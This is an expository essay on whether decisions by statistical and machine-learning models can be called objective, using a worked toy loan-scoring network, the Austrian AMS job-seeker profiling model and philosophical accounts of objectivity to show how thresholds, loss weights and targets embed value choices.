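# Can a statistical model's decision be objective? Explanation, justification and comments on model code

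## How a model reaches a decision, and why people call it objective

A statistical model is a rule that turns a description of a new case into a score, using numbers fitted to past cases. Banks score loan applicants this way, employers score job candidates, and some courts score defendants who ask for bail. The organisation then acts on the score, usually by comparing it with a cut-off. Defenders often call these decisions objective because they come from a computation and not from an official's impression of the person. Manley (2020), in *Machine learning and the myth of neutral decision making*, lists the reasons organisations typically give for adopting such models: lower costs, fewer inconsistencies, and a neutral process that avoids claims of bias.

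Whether the word "objective" fits depends partly on how the model gets from the description to the decision. In a small model, a reader can follow every step by hand.

### A lender's network

Imagine a lender that decides on loans with a very small neural network, a kind of statistical model built from simple units that each do one piece of arithmetic. The network takes two inputs, both in tens of thousands: the applicant's yearly income, x1, and the applicant's existing debt, x2. Between the inputs and the score sit two units:

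h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x2 − 1)

"max(0, …)" means the larger of zero and the quantity after the comma. So h1 is the amount by which income exceeds debt, or zero if it does not, and h2 is the amount by which debt exceeds 10,000, or zero if debt is lower. Engineers call a unit that computes this maximum a ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit". Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes its graph as two straight lines. Engineers use it for the bend where the lines meet, which lets debt count for more above a certain level than below it. Without the bend, any stack of units would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, in which an extra 10,000 of debt lowers every applicant's score by the same number of points.

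The network then combines the two units into a score:

s = 2·h1 − 3·h2 − 1

The lender approves the loan if s is above 0, so 0 is the threshold, the score at which the decision changes.

The 2, the −3 and the −1 are weights, the numbers in a network that are set during training. The units also contain weights, which are easy to overlook because they are all 1, −1 or 0. Written out in full, h1 is max(0, 1·x1 − 1·x2 + 0) and h2 is max(0, 0·x1 + 1·x2 − 1), so the network has nine weights. Networks in commercial use may have millions or billions, but they use the same kind of arithmetic.

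An applicant with an income of 30,000 and a debt of 20,000 has x1 = 3 and x2 = 2. Then h1 = 3 − 2 = 1 and h2 = 2 − 1 = 1, and the score is 2·1 − 3·1 − 1 = −2. This is below the threshold, so the lender refuses the loan. Another applicant with the same income but only 10,000 of debt has h1 = 2, h2 = 0 and a score of 3, so the lender approves the loan.

### Where the weights come from

A learning algorithm is the procedure that sets a model's numbers from data, so nobody at the lender needs to have chosen a weight of −3 for debt above 10,000. The lender runs the learning algorithm on old records, then runs only the resulting model on new applicants. A textbook chapter, *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, separates this kind of automation from two others. In one, programmers translate an existing written policy into software. In the other, a computer learns to reproduce informal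 judgements that people made in the past. The lender's computer instead derives the rule from patterns in how earlier borrowers actually repaid.

To do this, the learning algorithm needs a loss function, which measures how wrong the model is. Training consists of reducing that loss. Google describes this as a cycle, repeated many times, in which the system processes a batch of past examples, compares each prediction with the known outcome, adds up the losses, and adjusts the weights to reduce the total.

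A common loss function for yes-or-no outcomes first turns the score into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which maps a score of 0 to 50 percent and a score of −2 to about 12 percent. The loss for one record is then the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. Suppose that, partway through training, the weights have the values above, and the next record is a past borrower who also had an income of 30,000 and a debt of 20,000, and who repaid. The model gave repayment a probability of 12 percent, so the loss is −ln(0.12), or about 2.1. If the borrower had defaulted, the loss would have been about 0.13.

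The learning algorithm now calculates which way to change each weight to lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in that direction. With a step size of 0.1, and leaving the weights inside the units unchanged for simplicity, the three weights in the score go from 2, −3 and −1 to about 2.09, −2.91 and −0.91. The same borrower's score rises from −2 to −1.74, and the probability from 12 to 15 percent. A record of a similar borrower who defaulted would move the weights the other way, though less far. Over many thousands of records, these changes roughly cancel out, the total loss stops falling, and the lender freezes the weights.

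Engineers also call the loss function the "objective function". "Objective" here is a noun meaning a goal, though some readers may take the name as a sign that the model is impartial. A model that does well on its objective function has come close to the goal its designers set, whatever that goal was. The German term, *Zielfunktion*, literally "goal function", avoids the ambiguity. Manley calls the objective function itself "highly subjective", because it depends on policy decisions about what to aim for and how heavily to count each kind of error.

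### A score that officials called objective

The best documented case of officials calling a score objective comes from Austria. From 2016 its public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), developed a model to estimate how likely each unemployed person was to find work. Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018) describe the method in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*, on behalf of Synthesis Forschung, the Viennese research firm that built the model.

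The model is a logistic regression, which is older and simpler than a neural network and has no units between its inputs and its output. It adds up one weight for each fact about the person and puts the total through the same logistic function as above. The developers fitted the weights by maximum likelihood, which means they chose the weights that made the recorded outcomes most probable. This amounts to minimising the loss function just described. The model had 96 versions, for different groups of people, lengths of unemployment and definitions of success, and Holl and colleagues printed one as an example.

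That formula starts from 0.10, the value for a man under 30 with Austrian citizenship, only compulsory schooling, no health impairment, a service job, a steady work record and a home in a favourable district. The logistic function turns 0.10 into a 52 percent chance of "integration". A completed apprenticeship adds 0.28, which raises the chance to 59 percent. Being a woman subtracts 0.14, being 50 or over subtracts 0.70, and a health impairment subtracts 0.67. A woman of 50 who otherwise matched the young man would have a total of −0.74, or a chance of about 32 percent.

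People went into the high group if their chance of at least 90 days' unsubsidised work within seven months was above 66 percent. They went into the low group if their chance of at least 180 days' work within two years was below 25 percent. Everybody else went into the middle group. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) reports that the group was to influence what help a person would get, and that the AMS meant to concentrate its spending on the middle group.

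The deduction for women caused a public row, and Austria's ombud for equal treatment sent the AMS twenty questions. Herbert Buchinger, who chaired the service's board, answered them in an April 2019 letter, *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus* ("Assessment of Job Seekers by Means of an Algorithm"). In the closing summary, he wrote that the service strove for "größtmögliche Objektivität", which Allhutter and colleagues translate as "the highest objectivity possible". He explained this as the predicted chance following the real chances on the labour market as closely as possible. The English translation, which Höltgen and Williamson also quote in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (2024), leaves out a few words from the middle of the sentence, where Buchinger makes the same claim for the sorting of people into groups.

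To support the claim, Buchinger argued in the rest of the letter that the negative weights for women and older people only translate the observation that these groups find work less often. In cases of long unemployment, women found work more often, and the models gave them a bonus. The letter also reports that of every 100 people whom the model placed in the high group at the start of their unemployment, at least 80 reached the target, compared with no more than 15 of every 100 in the low group. But Buchinger called the program only an "assistance system" and said that advisers would still choose the support and could correct the score.

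The system never went into regular use. Advisers would have had to use it from January 2021, but the data protection authority stopped it in August 2020 and the AMS deleted the data. A court annulled the ban five years later. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the head of the AMS, Johannes Kopf, ruled out reviving the system and said that today one would probably use AI instead of regression.

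### The argument

Buchinger's claim concerned one model and one sense of the word. The more general view, that a learned model's decision is objective because it follows from numbers and one can explain it by quantitative criteria, comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

(1) The decision follows by a fixed rule from numbers.

(2) One can state that rule in full as quantitative criteria.

(3) A decision so stated is objective.

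Therefore the model's decision is objective.

Premise (1) is appealing because human decisions can be inconsistent. Two loan officers may treat the same application differently, and one officer may treat it differently before and after lunch. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* counts this inconsistency as a form of arbitrariness. Institutions wrote formal rules and procedures partly to prevent it. Software goes further because it requires a fixed scheme and applies it the same way every time. The chapter makes this point about rules written by people, but it seems to apply to a learned rule too, once training ends and the weights are fixed. The lender's network always gives −2 for an income of 3 and a debt of 2. Holl and colleagues likewise note that everyone with the same combination of characteristics receives the same chance.

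Premise (2) relies on the fact that a model, unlike an official's intuition, is written down. A quantitative criterion is a numerical condition that a case meets or fails. The lender's whole policy is one such criterion: approve if 2·max(0, x1 − x2) − 3·max(0, x2 − 1) is greater than 1. For the refused applicant this expression equals −1, so the case fails. The Austrian example model takes a couple of dozen lines to print. Because every input falls into one of a few categories, Holl and colleagues could also describe the model as a table of 81,000 rows, one for each possible kind of person, with the chance in the last column. A larger ReLU network needs a much longer statement, but it is still finite arithmetic, and one can rewrite it exactly as a set of branches, each with a linear formula.

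Ordinary usage supports premise (3). An applicant who hears that the loan officer "had a bad feeling" will suspect that another officer might have said yes. If the reason given is instead a score of −2 against a threshold of 0, the applicant can check the sum, and so can anyone else, whatever they think of the applicant. Höltgen and Williamson trace the impression of objectivity partly to quantification in general and partly to a belief, common around machine learning, that data "speak for themselves". A good record of predictions strengthens the impression, and so does a comparison with human judgement. When the AMS compared pilot predictions with its advisers' assessments, the two agreed in three cases out of four, and the advisers tended to be slightly more pessimistic. Austria's ombudsman board repeated the finding about pessimism in a report on the system. Allhutter and colleagues see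 in it an implication that the advisers are prejudiced and that the algorithm offers a way around their prejudice.

If the three premises are true, the conclusion follows, provided that "objective" means the same thing in premise (3) as in the conclusion. The word has several senses, and Buchinger evidently thought it necessary to specify one. If the argument is sound, the person with an income of 30,000 and a debt of 20,000 has no grounds to complain that the refusal was somebody's opinion. They can dispute only the two figures on the form and the arithmetic.

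## What "objective" can mean

A refused applicant who calls the lender's decision "not objective" might mean any of several things. The score may be wrong about the applicant's finances. The lender may care too much about its losses and too little about people who need a loan. A different model might have approved the same application. Answering one of these complaints may not answer the others. We therefore need to settle what "objective" means before we can judge premise (3), that a decision stated in full as quantitative criteria is objective.

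Most of the work on what "objective" means has been done by philosophers of science. According to Koskinen's *Values and Objectivity*, their debate has centred for half a century on two accounts of objectivity, as faithfulness to facts and as freedom from values. Philosophers now reject both almost unanimously. Outside philosophy, though, people who demand objectivity from judges, officials or journalists often still want them to set their values aside.

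### Faithfulness to facts

A claim is objective in this sense if it matches how things are, independently of who makes it. For example, two people may disagree about whether a room is hot, but its temperature is the same for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* notes that this makes "objective" a "success word", meaning that a false claim cannot be objective, however carefully someone arrived at it.

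The philosopher Thomas Nagel described in 1986 how people get from such examples to a general idea. First, they realise that things cause their perceptions by acting on their bodies. Next, they realise that the qualities that cause these perceptions also affect other things and can exist when nobody perceives them, so a quality's true nature need not resemble its appearance. Finally, they try to form a conception of that nature that does not depend on any point of view. Nagel called this conception the "view from nowhere". A year earlier, Bernard Williams had called it the "absolute conception" of the world.

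Such a conception would settle disputes between observers, and it could explain both how tall the tree is and why it looks different from different places. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people can get these benefits in other ways. A rule that the most senior person is always right also settles disputes, and a theory can predict well without describing what is really there. The last point matters for models because their makers tend to offer good predictions as evidence that a model is faithful to the facts.

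The main difficulty is that we can check a claim against the world only through some observation or theory, and the evidence often fits more than one theory. If the police find Jones's fingerprints on the knife used in a murder, Jones may be the murderer, or may have used the knife earlier for cooking. Koskinen (2020), in *Objectivity in contexts*, concludes that a usable definition of objectivity should not refer to things as they are independently of us.

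If objective facts have to be independent of people in general, as a tree's height is, there are no objective facts about the labour market, because a person's chance of finding work depends on employers, laws and other applicants. In a weaker sense, a claim about social facts is objective if it matches them and does not depend on who makes it. Buchinger, the board chair of the Austrian employment service, seems to have had this sense in mind when he explained objectivity as predicted chances that follow the real chances on the labour market. His explanation assumes that such real chances exist.

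### Value-freedom

Objectivity can also describe the reasoning that led to a result. Reasoning has value-free objectivity if no moral, social or political value enters it. The sociologist Max Weber gave an early version of this ideal in 1904, arguing that values inevitably guide which questions social scientists ask but must not enter the research itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides research into choosing a problem, gathering evidence, accepting an answer and applying it, and the ideal covers only gathering evidence and accepting an answer. A lender can therefore study defaults because it wants higher profits without violating the ideal, but an analyst who discards records because they embarrass the lender violates it.

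The ideal permits some values even there. Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, observed that scientists choose between theories partly by their accuracy, simplicity and coherence. Philosophers call these epistemic values because they seem to be related to truth. No defender of the ideal objects to using them to choose between, for example, a complicated curve that fits the data closely and a simple one that fits less closely. Isaac Levi argued in 1960 that scientists who have committed themselves to their profession's "canons of inference" need no further value judgements to decide which hypotheses to accept. For example, if a profession agrees to reject a hypothesis when data at least as extreme as those observed would occur less than 5 percent of the time if it were true, the individual scientist only has to calculate that percentage.

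The objection that has produced the largest literature, put forward by Richard Rudner in 1953, concerns inductive risk, the risk of error in going beyond the evidence when someone must weigh the harm those errors would do. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Some patients die of side effects if a regulator wrongly declares a drug safe, and others die for lack of treatment if it wrongly declares the drug unsafe. More data would make both mistakes less likely, but the regulator would still have to decide how to weigh one against the other.

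Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and leave the decision to somebody else. The philosopher Heather Douglas objected, citing experiments on whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Experts often disagreed about whether a tissue sample was cancerous, and cautious and lenient classifications risked different errors, so they had to choose between them before there was any probability to report. Levi's position offers another reply, though it seems to move the value judgement more than remove it, since the profession had to choose the 5 percent.

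This seems a good answer for research on poisons. It is weaker where nobody can foresee any use for the result, as Koskinen concedes for some theoretical physics. Loan decisions are much more like research on poisons. Still, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the value-free ideal may be worth keeping as a first approximation, because nobody has a general theory of which values help research and which damage it.

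### Eight senses that one can check

Many other meanings are in use. John's *Objectivity in Science* reprints a list of 13. The shorter list in Douglas's *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity* (2013) is more useful here because it includes only senses that people can check in practice. It leaves out the absolute conception, since nobody can find out whether a piece of knowledge is independent of all human knowers. The senses on the list all come in degrees, and Douglas sorts them by whether one would examine people's dealings with the world, a person's reasoning, or the way a group reaches its results.

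Two senses of "objective" concern how people interact with the world. A belief has *manipulable* objectivity if people can reliably use it to get other things done. Someone who drinks from a glass of water, refills it and drinks again has good reason to trust their beliefs about the glass. If the glass dissolved in their hand, they would suspect an illusion. Scientists have the same kind of reason to believe in electrons, which they use in microscopes to make images of other things.

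A result has *convergent* objectivity if independent routes to the question give the same answer. For example, a birdwatcher may identify a species by its colouring and then hear that species' song. The Celsius and Fahrenheit readings on a single thermometer are not independent. They always agree because a formula converts one into the other, so their agreement is no evidence that the thermometer works. An infrared scan that gives nearly the same temperature is better evidence.

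Whether a person's reasoning is objective depends on the part that values play in it. Reasoning is *detached* if the person does not let a wish take the place of evidence. In *Is Science Really Value Free and Objective?*, Brown gives the example of somebody who fails this test by denying climate change because they dislike regulation. Reasoning is *value-free* if no moral, social or political value enters it, as when someone adds up a restaurant bill. People often confuse the two. A mushroom picker might be fairly sure that a mushroom is edible but decline to call it safe, because poisoning would be far worse than a missed meal. This reasoning is detached, because the picker looked at the evidence honestly, but it is not value-free, because the picker considered how bad each mistake would be. Douglas would still require reasoning to be detached, but not value-free.

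Reasoning is *value-neutral* if it takes a balanced position among the values people hold on the question. An overview of a dispute about a new factory, for example, might give fair weight to both the jobs and the health risks. Douglas does not always recommend this, since a middle position is a bad one if one of the positions is racist.

The last three senses apply to groups. A result has *procedural* objectivity if it is the same whoever carries out the procedure. Every marker who uses the answer key to a multiple-choice exam should arrive at the same total. A judgement has *concordant* objectivity if competent people reach it independently. If five passers-by, questioned separately, all say the car was red, it probably was. Agreement is more impressive without a fixed procedure, because people have more opportunity to differ.

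A conclusion has *interactive* objectivity if it has come through open argument, in which people criticise each other's claims and try to find out why they disagree. A good jury works like this. The philosopher Helen Longino has proposed that a scientific community needs four things: places to publish criticism, members who change their views in response to it, shared standards, and roughly equal intellectual authority among those qualified to take part. Both concordant and interactive objectivity depend on who belongs to the group. Like-minded people may agree only because they share a bias, while very different people may lack the common standards they need for an argument.

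### Why one sense does not guarantee another

Douglas argues that none of these senses brings all the others with it, so showing that a model is objective in one sense does not show that it is objective in all of them. Procedural objectivity is the most important sense for models, and the one a fixed calculation seems most likely to meet. A rigid procedure removes the judgement of the person who applies it, but its design can contain values. The designers decide which facts about a case count when they choose the inputs, and the procedure ignores the rest, even if a person would think them relevant. They also choose thresholds, which set how much evidence is enough for one outcome instead of another.

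Suppose the lender from the previous section moves its threshold from 0 to −3. The applicant with a score of −2 now gets the loan. Everyone who applies the new rule still gets the same result, so it is as procedurally objective as the old one. But the lender now accepts more defaults in order to refuse fewer people who would have repaid, and that preference did not come from the arithmetic.

Procedural objectivity does not guarantee faithfulness to facts either. John imagines an examiner who follows the marking guidelines exactly but suspects that they are a hopeless guide to the candidates' ability. Any other examiner who followed them would give the same marks, but those marks could still be inaccurate.

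Other senses of "objective" can also occur without each other. A researcher with no wish for any particular result may still record a number wrongly or trust a faulty instrument, so detachment does not guarantee convergence. One person can achieve convergence alone by using two methods, so it is not just a form of agreement between people. Douglas counts 42 ways in which a sense from one group might reduce to a sense from another, and the paper discusses only the most plausible ones, so it does not strictly prove that every reduction fails. But anyone who wants a single core meaning would have to derive all the other senses from it, and these examples make that look difficult.

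The senses can still support each other. An official who has to follow a fixed procedure has fewer chances to act on a grudge, and the people who write the procedure may notice values they would otherwise have missed. When people call something objective, they usually mean that it has several of these qualities. This creates a risk for the argument about learned models, because someone may call a decision objective after checking only that the calculation is the same for everyone, and listeners may assume that the decision has the other qualities too.

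### How fixed procedures came to seem objective

People began to associate objectivity with fixed procedures fairly recently. Medieval philosophers used "objective" for things as they appear to the mind, which is nearly the reverse of the modern meaning. The historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison found that objectivity became a scientific virtue only in the nineteenth century. Eighteenth-century botanical illustrators aimed for what Daston and Galison call "truth to nature", drawing the ideal type of a plant without the blemishes of the specimen in front of them.

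A different ideal, *mechanical objectivity*, arrived with photography. Scientists were now supposed to restrain themselves and let a machine or an invariable routine produce the image. Tidying up a drawing of a leaf, which had been good work by the older standard, now counted as distorting the evidence. In the twentieth century many scientists came to value trained judgement again, because it can take an expert to see a pattern in the data. John stresses that the later ideals did not simply replace the earlier ones, and that all of them still influence what people call objective. Douglas reads mechanical objectivity as a mixture, in which people followed rules (procedural) to restrain themselves (detached) and believed that this would give reliable results (convergent).

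Another historian, Theodore Porter, asked why governments came to rely on numbers. *Trust in Numbers* (1995) covers British actuaries in the mid-nineteenth century, French state engineers, and the US Army Corps of Engineers between 1920 and 1960. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Porter argues that quantitative procedures began in commerce and administration and then spread to the sciences. Porter also argues that officials adopt these procedures out of weakness. Experts with enough social standing and political support can defend a decision as their own best judgement. Officials without these advantages face suspicion, so they have to put their decisions in a form that outsiders can inspect. In 1969, for example, the Nixon administration proposed tying US social security payments to the consumer price index, so that increases would be automatic instead of depending on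 political bargaining.

Hacking (2015), in *Let's Not Talk About Objectivity*, draws a more cheerful lesson from the same history. He argues that democracies have to reach agreement without giving orders, and that without numbers all sides can trust, politics "would reduce to shouting or shooting". Both accounts explain why people trust numbers but leave open whether that trust is warranted. Porter's account partly fits the Austrian case. Buchinger made his claim of objectivity while the service was under public attack. But the service had begun work on the model well before then, so suspicion may better explain how officials defended the model than why they built it.

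### Whether to keep the word

Some philosophers think that a word with so many meanings does more harm than good. Hacking calls "objective" an "elevator word", like "true" and "real", because it raises the level of discussion without adding information. Saying "it is true that the cat is on the mat" adds nothing about the cat. Hacking prefers specific questions, such as whether to trust medical research funded by drug companies. When the *Lancet* published an estimate in 2006 that the invasion of Iraq had caused more than 600,000 deaths, critics accused those responsible for the estimate of lacking objectivity. Hacking thinks that they should have challenged the numbers. When the word "objective" is useful, it denies a particular failing, much as "real cream" means that the cream is not a substitute.

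Brown would also drop the word "objective", partly because it is hard to separate from the demand that science be value-free. Scientists can come close to meeting that demand only by ignoring the consequences of their work or by choosing work that has almost none, and Brown considers both irresponsible. Another reason is that "objective" has no clear opposite. Scientists publish their claims and methods, so other people can assess even a bad claim, and "ungrounded" or "wrong" describes it better than "subjective". Brown would instead ask whether scientists act with integrity by noticing the choices they make, taking responsibility for them and admitting the limits of what they know.

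Brown also considers a defence by Jack Wright, who holds that a claim is objective to the extent that its makers stepped back from the features of their situation relevant to some goal. Brown replies that this makes objectivity depend too much on the goal. If chemical companies decide that the goal of toxicity research is to avoid burdensome regulation, researchers who "step back" from concerns about health will count as objective.

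Feminist philosophers have criticised misuse of the word "objective" for decades, but many still want to keep it. Sandra Harding, for example, thinks it is too powerful to give up and would rather show where people misuse it.

The risk account is the most developed case for keeping the word "objective". *Defending a Risk Account of Scientific Objectivity* (Koskinen 2018) introduced it, and Koskinen later refined it. On this account, to call something objective is to say that one relies on it and that others can safely do so too, because people have dealt effectively with important risks of error that come from our own failings as knowers. This gives Douglas's senses something in common, since each identifies either such a risk or a way to reduce one. For example, fixed procedures protect against individual quirks, and independent methods protect against illusions.

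Not every mistake is a failure of objectivity. If an instrument breaks, researchers discard the readings without accusing anybody of being subjective. If a researcher overlooks some data out of ignorance and includes them as soon as a colleague points them out, that is not a failure of objectivity either. Koskinen also speaks of reliance where other philosophers speak of trust, because a method can fail us but, unlike a person, cannot betray us.

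This is a good answer to the complaint that the senses have nothing in common, and it preserves Hacking's point that to call something objective is to deny that it has some failing. Against Brown, Koskinen adds that philosophers have long debated whether moral values themselves can be objective, which makes it hard to maintain that the word always involves value-freedom. As Koskinen acknowledges, the account does not determine whether any particular thing is objective, because it does not specify which risks are important or which remedies work. Two people could accept it and still disagree about the lender. One may worry about loan officers' moods, which do not affect a fixed calculation. The other may worry about a prejudice that the whole industry shares, which methods for screening out individual quirks do little to correct.

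Burch and Furman's *Objectivity in science and law* extends the risk account from science to the law, which brings it closer to decisions about individual people. Learned models complicate the account. Koskinen (2023) notes in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that philosophers usually take trust to be possible only between agents who can answer for their actions, which is a problem when nobody can follow how an AI tool works. An applicant might rely on the lender's network, but could hold only the lender responsible for it.

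### What one would check about a model

In practice, Hacking's advice and Koskinen's account lead to a similar requirement, that anyone who calls a model's decision objective should be able to say which failing they have ruled out and how. The table lists what they would have to check about the lender's model under each sense of "objective".

| Sense of "objective" | What one would have to check |
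|---|---|
| Faithfulness to facts | Whether the score matches the applicant's real prospects of repaying, whatever anyone believes about them |
| Manipulable | Whether people can reliably use the scores for something else, such as working out how much money to set aside for losses |
| Convergent | Whether a different method, with separate evidence, gives the same answer about the same applicant |
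| Detached | Whether the developers accepted results that they disliked, or kept adjusting the model until they got the ones they wanted |
| Value-free | Whether any moral, social or political value influenced the data, the inputs, the loss function or the threshold |
| Value-neutral | Whose interests those choices favour, and whether the balance between them is fair |
| Procedural | Whether the same applicant gets the same result whoever fills in the form and runs the model |
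| Concordant | Whether competent people who assess the application separately agree with each other and with the model |
| Interactive | Whether applicants, regulators and outside experts can criticise the model, and whether the lender changes it when they are right |
| Koskinen's risk account | Which human failings matter most in lending, what the lender has done about them, and whether it works |

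## What a fixed rule secures, and the choices built into it

Premise (1) of the argument for calling a model's decision objective was that the decision follows from numbers by a fixed rule. The lender's small network does apply one rule to everyone, and this has practical advantages beyond consistency. The lender can test the rule on old records before using it on anyone, which it could not do with a loan officer's intuition. If the lender finds a mistake in the rule, it can correct it for all later applicants at once, although the mistake affects every applicant until then.

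### Formulas and experts

This consistency would be worth little if the rule predicted badly, but formulas compare well with experts. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* compares two ways of combining the facts about a person into a prediction. In the clinical method, a professional does this by thinking the case over, sometimes with colleagues at a case conference. In the mechanical method, an equation or another formal procedure does it. Both methods can use the same facts, including an interviewer's ratings, so the mechanical method keeps human impressions out of only the last step, when the facts are combined. Across 136 studies of many different outcomes, the mechanical method was almost always at least as accurate as the clinical one.

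*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled the results of studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical predictions were about 10 percent more accurate on average than experts' predictions, but they were substantially better in only 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis. People may still prefer a formula that is only as accurate as an expert, because it is cheaper to run and others can check it.

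Part of the formula's advantage may come from consistency. Suppose an applicant's real chance of default is 15 percent, and the lender refuses anyone above 20 percent. One loan officer estimates the chance at 5 percent and another at 25 percent. Their estimates are right on average, but only the first officer would approve the loan. A formula that always returned the average of their estimates would be right without containing any information the officers lack. The gain disappears if the officers share an error, such as both estimating 25 percent, because the formula would then return 25 percent too.

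These comparisons also cannot show whether the outcome was the right one to predict, even when they show that a formula predicts it more accurately than an expert does.

### What people want from an automated judge

Schenk (2025), in *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI*, tested whether people value the mechanical application of rules when an AI system judges someone. Between 2021 and 2023, 793 students at the universities of Zurich and Lucerne read short descriptions of an AI that decides, without any human involvement, whether to convict a person of an assault that caused minor injuries. The descriptions varied in whether the AI always reached the same decision when the course of events was the same, and in whether it could empathise with the accused and the victim. Students rated how acceptable it was to use the AI on a scale from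 1 to 5. Most rated all four combinations, which gave 3,007 ratings.

Deciding the same way in the same circumstances raised acceptance by 0.26 points, and empathy raised it by 0.45. Empathy had a larger effect for students who cared more about their connections with other people and about helping society, which Schenk had also asked about. In the fuller analysis, empathy added 0.44 points for a student with an average score on these questions, and this effect grew by 0.26 for each extra point on the five-point scale. Empathy would therefore add about 0.70 points for a student one point above the average and only about 0.18, less than consistency, for a student one point below.

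The experiment suggests that people see some merit in a mechanical rule, but that many of them also want something such a rule is poorly suited to provide. The participants were Swiss students, not the general public, and no court uses an AI like the one they read about. Opinion was already divided in 2018, when a Pew Research Center survey, which Johnson cites in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, found that 40 percent of respondents thought computer programs could make decisions without human bias, while 58 percent thought programs would always reflect it.

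### When the same input gives different answers

Premise (1) also assumes that the rule stays fixed in use. A large language model, a neural network that writes text piece by piece, often does not meet this condition. At each step the model calculates a probability for every possible next piece, and the software usually draws one at random according to these probabilities. Suppose a lender asks such a model to answer yes or no to an application, and the model assigns "yes" a probability of 70 percent. The lender will then refuse about three in ten identical applications, and two runs on the same application will disagree 42 percent of the time.

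The usual fix is to switch off the random draw, so that the software always takes the most probable piece, or to start the random number generator from the same value each time. Small differences can remain because computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In the standard format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A provider's computers process many customers' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of the additions. If two pieces of text are almost equally probable, rounding can change which one the software picks, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ. Engineers can prevent this with software that adds in the same order however many requests arrive, though it usually runs more slowly. The lender must also make sure that the provider does not replace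 the model with a newer version, since even retraining the same kind of network can change some people's results.

None of these fixes helps when two applicants describe the same circumstances in different words. The inputs differ, so the model may output "yes" for one and "no" for the other every time it runs. A network that takes only income and debt as inputs avoids this problem, but only because somebody has already decided that nothing else about the applicant counts.

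### What the threshold assumes about costs

The main objection to calling a fixed rule objective is based on decisions of this kind. Douglas made the general point that a rigid procedure can contain values in its design. The effect of those values is easiest to calculate for the threshold.

Let p be the chance that an applicant defaults, D the cost of a default, and R the cost of refusing someone who would have repaid. Approving the loan has an expected cost of p·D, because it goes wrong only if the applicant defaults. Refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − p)·R. Approval is the cheaper choice when

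p·D < (1 − p)·R

which is the same as

p < R / (R + D)

If a default costs 9 and refusing a good customer costs 1, the lender should approve when the chance of default is below 1/10. If a default costs 4, the limit is 1/5.

An applicant has an income of 23,700 and a debt of 10,000. The lender's network gives a score of 1.74, which the logistic function converts to an 85 percent chance of repayment, or a 15 percent chance of default. If a default costs 9 and refusing someone who would repay costs 1, the expected cost is 1.35 for approving and 0.85 for refusing, so the lender refuses. If a default costs 4 instead, the expected cost of approving falls to 0.60, so the lender approves the same applicant on the same evidence.

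The lender's original threshold of 0 also implies a view about costs, even if nobody at the lender formed one. A score of 0 corresponds to a 50 percent chance of default, so approving everyone above it makes sense if a default costs as much as losing a good customer. The lower threshold of −3 would make sense only if losing a good customer cost about 20 times as much as a default.

The lender's accounts show what it loses on a default and how much interest it gives up by refusing a good customer, but they do not show whose losses ought to count. If the 9 and the 1 are the lender's own losses, they leave out the harm to a good applicant who is refused a loan. Leaving out that harm is also a choice about whose losses count. If the lender counts it as 1.25, the loss from a wrong refusal rises to 2.25 and the limit rises from 10 to 20 percent, exactly as if the loss from a default had fallen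 to 4.

### Costs inside the model

This is the problem of inductive risk, and Richard Jeffrey's reply to it seems to fit the case well. The developers could report a 15 percent chance of default and leave the threshold to whoever is responsible for the loans. In *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, Karaca (2021) retells Jeffrey's example of a doctor deciding whether to give a child a polio vaccine and a vet deciding whether to give it to a monkey. Both can use the same probability that the vaccine is free of active virus but weigh the possible harm differently. This is good advice for any model that reports probabilities, because people can then argue about how bad each kind of error would be without changing the model.

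Karaca argues that values can enter before there is anything to report. In cost-sensitive training, the developers assign a cost to each kind of error, and the learning algorithm minimises the total cost instead of the number of errors. In Karaca's main example, also about a bank, a bank that values security over risk-taking will set a higher cost for accepting a bad customer than for rejecting a good one. A bank with the opposite priorities will do the reverse. Even if both banks use the same past records, training will give their models different weights.

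Suppose that 100 past borrowers had identical records and 15 of them defaulted. Training with the ordinary logarithmic loss pushes their predicted chance of default towards 15 percent, which minimises the total loss. If the developers multiply the loss for each defaulter by 9, the 15 defaulters count as 135, and the best prediction becomes 135/(135 + 85), or about 61 percent. With a factor of 4, it becomes 60/(60 + 85), or about 41 percent. A lender that refuses anyone above 50 percent will refuse these people under the first factor and approve them under the second, just as when it moved the threshold. But the preference is now built into the model's weights. Anyone who takes 61 percent for the real frequency of default, which is 15 percent, will be badly wrong and could not discover this from the number alone.

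Giving every error the same weight is also a choice. It means the developers are aiming for accuracy, which can be a poor goal when one outcome is rare. If 5 in 100 borrowers default, a model that approves everybody is 95 percent accurate. The same can happen with cancer, Karaca's example of a rare condition, where a missed case is usually much worse than an unnecessary further test.

### Choosing what to predict

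Whether a prediction counts as an error depends on the target, the outcome that the model learns to predict. A lender might count a loan as a default when a payment is 30 days late, or 90, or only when it no longer expects to get the money back. The Austrian employment service used two different targets for the same people. A lender's records also show repayment only for the people it lent to, so they contain little about the kinds of applicant it used to refuse.

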